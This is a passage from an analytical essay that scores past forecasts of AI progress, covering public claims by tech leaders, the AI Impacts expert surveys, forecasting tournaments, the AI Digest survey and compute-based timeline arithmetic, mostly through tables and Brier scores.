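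The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks. A prediction made in 1990 that AI would take 50 years could not have failed by 2012, so only shorter-range predictions could have failed by then. The range of forecasters was also narrow. Muehlhauser could trace about 70% of the forecasts in one published collection of individual forecasts to just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

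Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Research on expert judgement finds that experts do well when a task repeats, breaks into parts and gives quick feedback. Forecasting when human-level AI will arrive has almost none of these features, because the event has never happened and most forecasters retire before they learn whether they were right. Conditions are more favourable for forecasting next year's models.

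### Recent claims and their outcomes

The table lists twelve recent claims in roughly chronological order. They are well-known examples, not a random sample. Most of the quotations come from jessicata's list, which rarely records the setting. Claims without quotation marks are paraphrases.

| Who | Claim | Made | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed |
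| Aidan McLau, AI researcher | A 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed by about nine months |
| Sam Altman | AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce | Essay, January 2025 | End of 2025 | Partly true |
| Gary Marcus | No AI system will complete "more than 4 of the AI 2027 Marcus-Brundage tasks" | 2025 | End of 2025 | Correct |
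| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | AI will replace most programmers within a year | AI + Biotechnology Summit, Washington, April 2025 | April 2026 | Missed |
| Eric Schmidt | "world-class mathematicians emerge in the next one year that are AI based" | July 2025, probably on the *Moonshots* podcast | July 2026 | Correct, or about two months late |
| Gary Marcus | Schmidt's mathematics forecast is "pure fantasy" | In response to Schmidt | July 2026 | Wrong |
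| Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic researcher | Models will "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours) by mid-2026" | 2025 | Mid-2026 | Correct at a 50% success rate |
| OpenAI | "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries" | 2025 | End of 2026 | Far too cautious |
| Elon Musk | Digital superintelligence may come this year; if not, "next year for sure" | 2025 | End of 2026 | Open |
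| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Davos, January 2026 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Dario Amodei | AI may be 6 to 12 months from doing most or all software engineering | Davos, January 2026 | January 2027 | Open |

Mathematics produced the largest surprises. Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who predicted them. The Singju Post's *Ex-Google CEO* (2025) dates Schmidt's *Moonshots* interview to 17 July 2025. If he made the forecast there, the year it covered ended two months before OpenAI published its Millennium Prize solution. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, so it would be petty to count the forecast as a failure.

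McLau's forecast is useful because he gave a probability, 60%. His Brier score on the question is 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast, but he was only nine months early. Todd had given such a breakthrough a 7% chance by December 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. He says he had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

OpenAI was also too cautious. It expected "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 or later, but the more significant ones came about two years early.

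Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict. They argued that steady work is fairly predictable but insight isn't. On an Epoch AI podcast, one speaker said it would not be that surprising for AI to solve it within five years. A proof found with AI appeared in November 2026.

Schmidt made his two forecasts three months apart. The one about what AI could do in mathematics held up, but the one about programmers' jobs, which Straight Arrow News reported in *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*, did not. Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed in a similar way. In a later *Moonshots* interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, Schmidt described programmers becoming directors of programming systems, with the very best gaining in value. Openings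 for entry-level software engineers have fallen, though Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, cautions that AI may not be the cause.

Altman's forecast is hard to prove wrong because he used the word "may". Agents did start doing real programming work in 2025, but the change outside software was small. Todd estimates that 5.7% of work tasks were done with AI's help at the end of the year, and he still sees no large effect on employment or economic output.

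Marcus's record is mixed. His correct forecast concerned a list of hard tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had used for a bet. jessicata thought the best systems could perhaps pass the reading-comprehension task, and a commenter thought one model could probably also write 10,000 lines of bug-free code. By these estimates, AI could do at most two of the tasks. Anyone could check the forecast because it was precise and had a short deadline.

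Much of what Marcus writes can't be checked against a deadline. For example, Marcus (2025) argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI, which is a judgement about the past. His dismissal of Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy" could be checked because the forecast had a deadline, and the dismissal was wrong.

Schrittwieser didn't say how often a model had to succeed. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks around March 2026, and METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. Those figures are for a 50% success rate. At 80%, models had reached only about three hours in April 2026, according to Todd, so someone who wanted a reliable full day's work would judge that the forecast had failed.

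### Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code

There is now more than a year of evidence on Amodei's forecast of March 2025. When he made it, Claude was writing very little of Anthropic's code. Anthropic puts Claude's share of merged code in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, its programming agent. Amodei was therefore predicting that the share would rise from almost nothing to 90% within six months.

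When the six months ended, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found nothing close to the predicted 90% in the wider industry. Google had reported that AI generated more than 25% of its code, and Microsoft had said 20% to 30%, though both figures were already several months old. The Information asked Claude to assess the forecast, and the answer began "Grade: F". A startup founder told the same outlet that 90% was plausible for the parts of a website that users see, but that the share was much lower for the systems behind them.

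In October 2025 Amodei defended the forecast at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. He told Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, that it had come true at Anthropic and at several companies Anthropic works with. Amodei limited the claim to many teams at Anthropic only after Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code. News reports repeated the claim without that limit.

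Redwood Research thought the journalists had behaved reasonably and that Amodei should have corrected the record. At the time, it estimated the figure for merged code at about 50%, and it guessed that the forecast would take 9 to 15 months to come true, between December 2025 and June 2026.

Estimates of the share of code written by AI were still inconsistent in January 2026. Cherny, who runs Claude Code, put the share at "pretty much 100%". Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) gave more than 90%. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company-wide figure was between 70% and 90%. The spokesperson's range is probably the best of the three because it covers the whole company and is the least flattering.

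Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged in May 2026. It explained in a footnote that its leaders' figure of 90% or more had included scripts and experimental code. It called the 80% figure conservative because it can't trace the origin of every line.

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic reported in the filing that Claude made more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes.

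| Meaning of "the code" | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | AI wrote about 29% of US Python functions on GitHub, in a study published in January 2026 | Failed |
| Lines merged at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025; over 80% in May 2026 | Missed the deadline |
| Contributions to Anthropic's codebase | Over 90% in September 2026 | True, but up to a year late |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | Leaders' estimates of 90% or more | Possibly true on time |
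| Code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% by October 2025 | True, at or soon after the deadline |

(GitHub is a site where programmers store and share code, and Python is a popular programming language.)

On the fairest reading, Amodei's prediction was wrong for the industry and too early for his own company. If contributions are roughly the same as merged lines of code, Anthropic passed 90% no later than 18 months after he spoke, but he had allowed only six months.

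Amodei's twelve-month forecast, that AI might be writing "essentially all" of the code, was for March 2026. Some engineers, including Cherny, had reached that point, but the company as a whole probably hadn't, given the figure for May. Because he had said "may", the forecast can't be called simply false.

Even if AI did write 90% of the code, productivity would rise less than that figure suggests. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. A reader replied that this could be true of merged code only if Anthropic had let its standards slip badly. Anthropic's own survey suggests a larger gain. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though the company suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

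Counting lines of code gives much larger numbers. Anthropic reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The October filing gives a figure of more than 45 times for the third quarter. Either output rose more than fivefold in one quarter, or the two figures measure different things (one is for a typical engineer, the other an average). Neither figure measures how much more useful work engineers did.

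### Do company leaders talk up their products?

People usually explain forecasts like Amodei's by his commercial interests. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so a forecast that AI will soon write nearly all code also advertises the product. Infobae relays the same complaint about the October filing. Some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion around the time of the filing, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Redwood Research adds that Amodei has an incentive to say his old forecasts came true as well as to make new ones. It was more worried that he failed to admit a miss than that the original forecast was bold.

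Some of these leaders' actions fit the theory less well. Amodei has called for a slowdown in the development of advanced models. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a 2026 statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Warning people about a product's power may also partly advertise it, but a theory that counts both boasts and warnings as marketing can't be tested by what leaders say.

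Checking what happened afterwards is more useful. Todd did this informally in October 2026 and found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

The cases above mostly fit this pattern. The forecast about Anthropic's code took up to 18 months to come true instead of six. Schmidt, who no longer runs a company, predicted AI mathematicians within 12 months, and they took around 14. By contrast, Simon's 1957 chess forecast took four times as long as he had allowed.

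There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on Todd's rule. He didn't list claims in advance and count how many came true. The rule is also very forgiving, because it lets a forecast take three times as long as promised. That gives Schmidt's April 2025 claim about programmers until April 2028, and Musk's 2024 claim even longer. Todd also looked at 18 months in which AI improved unusually fast, and the same leaders' forecasts would have looked much less accurate if progress had slowed.

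Amodei's view of his own record is similar to Todd's. He told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there", although he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. An error of a year or two is small in a ten-year forecast, but it is two to four times the length of a six-month forecast.

On balance, commercial incentives justify asking for independent evidence, but not assuming that a claim is false. When a company leader predicts that AI will be able to do something within the next year or so, it seems sensible to allow up to three times as long and otherwise take the prediction seriously. The record offers much less support for leaders' claims about jobs, or for claims that AI will be smarter than anyone at everything.

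### Claims that are still open

The deadline for Musk's 2025 forecast of superintelligence is the end of December 2026, and the deadline for Amodei's Davos forecast about software engineering is a few weeks later. Amodei's looks closer to coming true, but Anthropic itself wrote in mid-2026 that Claude was still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue. Other open forecasts have later deadlines.

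| Who | Claim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | Humanoid home robots will be "all demo and very little product" | End of 2026 |
| Daniel Jeffries, technology writer | AI "will not be doing any job a human can do" | 2027 |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | "a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years" | 2028 |
| Sam Altman | "AGI will probably get developed during this president's term" | January 2029 |
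| Dario Amodei | Models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, and able to do any remote work | March 2029 |
| Ray Kurzweil | A computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge can't tell it from a person | 2029 |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" | November 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | AI able to invent major scientific hypotheses, as Einstein did with relativity | About 2030 |

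Amodei made this forecast at the same Council on Foreign Relations event as his forecast about code. He said it would take two, three or maybe four years, and put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent". People rarely quote this part, though it is easier to score than his remark about code. Using the midpoint of 75%, his Brier score will be 0.06 if he is right and 0.56 if he is wrong.

Forbes Australia reported that Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, gave his warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He didn't attach a number to "high risk", so anyone who scores the forecast will have to guess the probability he meant.

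Altman's forecast has a different problem, which is that people disagree about what counts as AGI. He and his critics could look at the same system in January 2029 and each claim to have been right.

A formal bet avoids some of this because both sides have to agree on the terms first. Kurzweil has one with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. In 2022 Marcus offered Musk a bet on AGI, and contributions from others brought the pool to $500,000. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) reported that Musk had not replied.

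## What surveys and forecasting tournaments got right and wrong

Surveys and forecasting tournaments are a better guide to what well-informed people expected than any list of famous remarks, because they put the same questions to many people and keep every answer, including ones too ordinary to be quoted in the press. A public bet tests a single claim, and only if both people agree to the terms.

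### A good result in 2016

In 2016 Katja Grace's team at AI Impacts asked 352 machine-learning researchers about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a history essay for a high-school class and beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. The researchers estimated how many years it would be until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. The paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

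In February 2023, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities graded the median answers in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. The researcher judged that AI had publicly achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, while the experts' answers implied about nine. The experts' Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything.

The grader then moved all the experts' dates earlier or later to see whether the score improved.

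| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every task takes 1.5 times as long as the experts said | 0.26 |
| Every task takes 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| The experts' actual answers | 0.21 |
| Every task comes 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every task comes 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| The same dates, shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

Moving the dates earlier or later made the score worse, so the experts as a group were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. The shuffled dates scored poorly, which suggests that the experts also knew something about which tasks would come first.

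Someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 tasks would become feasible, and gave every task the same 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the experts. The experts were right about the total but added little by predicting which tasks would make it up. The grading slightly understated their accuracy, because it mostly rounded their probabilities down. AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

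The blogger Scott Alexander judged the experts' forecasts even more favorably in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in Asterisk magazine. He compared their median dates with his own estimates of when AI first did each task. Their dates were too early for six tasks and too late for six. Only one task fell outside their 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would have won at Angry Birds by the time he made the comparison, and it hadn't.

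Both verdicts depend partly on subjective grading. Alexander counted the history essay as achieved in 2023, the year the experts had predicted. The Rethink Priorities grader didn't count it, because the survey had specified high marks and a history teacher had given one ChatGPT essay five out of nine.

### A much worse result in 2022

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording. Most of the respondents were new, though 45 had also answered in 2016. By Alexander's count, AI then achieved nine of the tasks before the new median dates and none after them. The experts had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of being achieved that early.

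AI had already done some of those tasks before the experts answered. Grace had kept them on the list so that the two surveys would match.

| Task | First achieved (Alexander's estimate) | Median date given in 2016 | Median date given in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2020 or 2021 | 2025 |
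| Write simple Python programs | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, and Alexander reports that judges ruled it had achieved five more of the tasks, which the experts had expected to take between four and ten years. When a task had already been done, the experts might have assumed that it couldn't have been, and decided that they had misunderstood it. But that can't explain their answers about these five, which were still undone.

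Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable, giving about three years for a task that seemed easy, five to ten for a middling one, and about 50 for a hard one. He compares this to Platt's Law, a joke that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. If everyone answered this way, all the predicted dates would have slipped by six years between 2016 and 2022, whereas they wouldn't have moved if everyone had a firm date in mind and learned nothing new. The median slip was three years, halfway between.

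If Alexander is right, the good score in 2016 was partly luck, because the middling tasks happened to take about five to ten years from then. By 2022, the same habit of guessing five to ten years produced answers that were years too late. He also found almost no relation (a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2) between the tasks that the 2022 experts expected soonest and the ones that AI achieved. They expected AI to achieve the Angry Birds task first, but it still hadn't when he wrote.

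How Grace's team worded a question also changed the answers. In 2016, researchers asked when AI would have a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song gave a median of ten years. Those asked for the chance of this within ten years gave a median of 27.5%. If the researchers had held settled opinions, the second median would have been 50%.

### Dates for human-level AI

The surveys' best-known questions are about when machines will be able to do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people. Neither is close to settled, but the changes in the answers are informative.

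| Survey | 50% chance of doing every task | 50% chance of automating every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

According to Portfolio, the expected wait for tasks fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years, with the largest change between the summer of 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The dates for occupations, from Alexander, Portfolio, and Sarma and colleagues, moved 26 years later and then 66 years earlier, which are large shifts for forecasts that were supposed to draw on expert knowledge.

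A forecaster who already uses all the evidence shouldn't be able to guess the direction of her next revision. If she could, she would make the revision now. The date for every task has moved earlier three times in a row, which might mean that respondents react too slowly to news. But three revisions are weak evidence, because if each were equally likely to go either way, all three would move the date earlier one time in eight.

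### The missed forecasts about mathematics

The largest errors measurable so far are in mathematics. In 2016 the experts' median date for AI proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. The 2023 respondents expected this to take 22 years, until about 2045, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. They expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem.

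In a December 2024 survey, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem like Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in about 2054, roughly 30 years away, according to Todd. That date had moved about four years later over the previous year, while the date for AI being able to do every task had moved five years earlier. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months after the survey.

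The two 2024 medians are also hard to reconcile, since machines that beat people at every task come 12 years before machines that solve a famous open problem. This isn't quite a contradiction, because a machine could be better than every living mathematician and still fail on a problem that no mathematician has solved. But the 12-year gap suggests that respondents expected mathematical discovery to be close to the last thing AI would manage.

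*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* did only a little better in 2025. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but only a 10% chance by 2027. The 2027 forecast has a Brier score of 0.81. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, but a quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030.

Forecasters who knew in 2024 how well reinforcement learning suits mathematics had some reason to expect faster progress there than in other research. But the wrong forecasts about theorems, open problems and the Olympiad question below probably reflect a single mistake.

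### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, partly to see whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds.

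*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI's results on tests. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions that test the understanding of long passages). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI reached that level in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

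| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treating each row as one yes-or-no forecast gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Both would have done much better by saying 50% every time. The superforecasters had the best records of anyone in the tournament but did worst on AI. One plausible reason is that they had earned those records mostly in geopolitics, where forecasts of little change are usually right.

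The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

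The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in AI, where this made their forecasts more accurate, and in hydrogen and carbon capture, where it made them less accurate. Their better result on AI may partly reflect enthusiasm for whatever technologies they study. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

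Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters failed to beat either the no-change rule or trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions suited these simple methods, because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The no-change rule would have been very inaccurate on the AI questions.

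The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is roughly the difference between an average performer and someone in the top sixth. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat extending the trend. For a quick forecast, this evidence supports extending the trend and preferring a group's median to the view of one impressive person.

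Forecasters on the website Metaculus also seem to find AI harder to predict than other subjects. Alexander describes how the forecaster Vasco Grilo compared the site's combined predictions with a formula that uses only how often an event has happened before. The predictions beat the formula by 1.25 points over all 1,373 questions, but by only 0.88 points over the 56 about AI. The site may simply have chosen harder questions about AI.

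The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term danger to trust. They compared each person's accuracy on the 38 questions with that person's estimates of various risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. Neither side in the argument about AI risk can therefore use the tournament's accuracy scores to support its case.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025. Most expected human-level AI soon, and three-quarters put the chance that it would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction, above 10%. People with these views might be expected to overestimate what AI would do in a year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025.

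| Question | Value around the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
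| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

(The revenue figures are annualised, which means that they show what the companies would earn in a year at their current rate.)

The benchmark forecasts were very good. On all five tests, the median forecast was closer to the result than a forecast of no change would have been, and on two it was almost exactly right. A few less careful forecasters predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest score Epoch AI thinks is possible.

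Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, by 20 points. Based on respondents' reasons, Epoch AI suggests that some relied on how hard the test seemed instead of extending its trend. Others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, because a model good at cybersecurity contests might also be good at cyberattacks.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI raised all three, which gives the forecasts a combined Brier score of 0.26, about the same as giving each a 50% chance. Respondents had doubted that a model could give much help with CBRN weapons to someone with only basic training, but Epoch AI concludes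 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could.

Revenue was the most surprising result. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew about 4.8-fold. The respondents expected about half the true amount, even though they were among the most enthusiastic people the survey could have asked.

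Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. As in the tournament, short-term accuracy didn't show whose long-term view was better. One reason, according to Epoch AI, is that some people expect scores to rise quickly but don't believe high scores bring AI much closer to replacing human workers.

### The expert panel and Todd's ranking

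The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The panel began in 2025, so few of its questions have been resolved, but actual results have already passed several of its forecasts for the end of 2026. The table uses Todd's figures except for the coding test, where the forecast comes from the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

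| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% from Todd, who was more optimistic than most | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 14% from the median expert | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours from most forecasters | 3 hours in April 2026 |
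| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% from most forecasters | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion from superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Most of the carefully chosen panel expected FrontierMath scores below 32% by the end of 2026. This is odd, because the AI Digest survey's respondents, who were mostly junior enthusiasts, had already correctly forecast 40% for the end of 2025.

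The coding result is less dramatic than it looks. A reader commented on the Institute's post that the set contained only 15 problems, so each one was worth almost seven points. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five, which was a real improvement, but a test this small can make a modest gain in ability look large. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025, perhaps from a different set of problems.

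Todd, who was on the panel, ranked the groups in October 2026. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months, and that experts had also underestimated it, but by less. He thought company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly.

The order of the first three groups agrees with other evidence. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts, according to Portfolio. For example, the public's median forecast was that AI would assist in 10% of US working hours by 2030, while the experts' median was 18%. The tournament also ranked superforecasters behind experts on AI. But the Institute reports that the panel's experts and superforecasters give similar answers to most questions, and that experts tend to predict more progress when the two groups differ. The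 gap between experts and superforecasters is probably too small to justify ignoring either group.

Company leaders' place in the ranking is much less certain because Todd judged them by their public statements rather than their answers to fixed questions.

An exception to the ranking was the panel's forecast of when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions. Superforecasters gave the earliest median date, 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

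Even they may have been too slow. An analysis by the Institute in July 2026 suggested that AI had matched superforecasters, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the Institute compared new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024, using statistical adjustments that become less reliable every month. The objection is reasonable, though Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the result, and the analysis suggested only that AI had matched superforecasters, not that it had beaten them. AI systems did, however, take first, second and fifth place in a Metaculus contest against people that September.

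*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to have a larger effect when the Institute repeated some of its summer 2025 questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Their median dates for very advanced AI were still more than 20 years away. Assuming that AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2100, the median expert expected this to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

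Those dates are later than 2042, the date AI Impacts respondents gave in 2024 for machines that can do every task, including physical ones. The panel's target looks easier, so its dates should have been earlier if the two groups agreed. The groups were different people answering differently worded questions, and the AI Impacts surveys show how much wording can matter. The panel's experts also disagree widely with each other, and their median of 2050 is the middle of a very wide spread. About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

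### Does everyone underestimate AI?

Todd claims in the title of his essay that almost everyone underestimates AI. The evidence for this since 2022 is strong for benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, but the claim doesn't hold for every period or subject. The 2016 respondents' forecasts were too early about as often as they were too late, and they overestimated how fast robots and game-playing programs would improve.

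SWE-bench Verified is the clearest recent case of a benchmark forecast that was too high, though only by seven points. Respondents had good reasons for expecting 88%. Companies were competing for high scores on the test, and benchmark scores often rise quickly to near the maximum once they start climbing. Epoch AI found that models had collectively solved 87% of the problems, but no single model had solved that many.

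The forecast about public concern was less accurate. Respondents expected the share of Americans who named technology as the country's top problem to rise to 2%, about three times the actual figure. Some who gave much higher forecasts thought job losses and safety worries would alarm people within the year. AI did improve quickly, as they expected, but the public didn't react as soon as they predicted.

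Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on economic output by now, and Todd agrees they were right. They deserve some credit, because several company leaders were predicting upheaval. But anyone who assumed no change would have made the same forecast, so it isn't evidence of much skill.

The harder test will come in 2030, when forecasts of AI's economic effects can be checked. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. If AI progresses moderately, all the groups expect it to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth, according to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*. If it progresses rapidly, only the AI industry specialists expect growth above 4% a year. These forecasts could prove too low, as the benchmark forecasts did, but the benchmark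 errors don't show that they will, because new technology often takes a long time to affect the economy.

Most of the recent underestimates also came from one large mistake, which affected dozens of questions. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and many forecasters expected the older, slower trend to return. A forecaster who responds by raising every estimate may overshoot. Todd had underestimated progress on FrontierMath and coding, but his median forecast for the leading AI companies' combined yearly revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic were at about $100 billion in July, so he thinks this forecast may be too high.

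## Forecasts built on computing trends and scenarios

Surveys rarely record how respondents arrived at their dates, but readers can inspect a model's inputs. Critics have re-examined the inputs of two well-known models of AI timelines, and the *AI 2027* team has graded its scenario's predictions.

### From trends to a date

Both models use effective compute. The modeller first estimates how much of it the target system would need for training, then divides by the amount used in the largest training run so far. The result is the gap. The yearly growth in effective compute is the product of three factors: growth in spending on training, in the number of operations a dollar buys, and in the efficiency of algorithms. If spending doubles, a dollar buys 1.5 times as many operations and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. The waiting time is then:

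Years until the gap closes = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose a target needs a billion (10⁹) times the effective compute of today's largest training run. Reaching it would take 9 years if effective compute grew tenfold each year, or about 13 years if it grew fivefold.

| Yearly growth | Millionfold gap | Billionfold gap | Trillionfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 15 years | 23 years | 30 years |
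| Fivefold | 9 years | 13 years | 17 years |
| Tenfold | 6 years | 9 years | 12 years |

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the recent rate at roughly tenfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the contribution of training compute alone, without better algorithms, at about fivefold.

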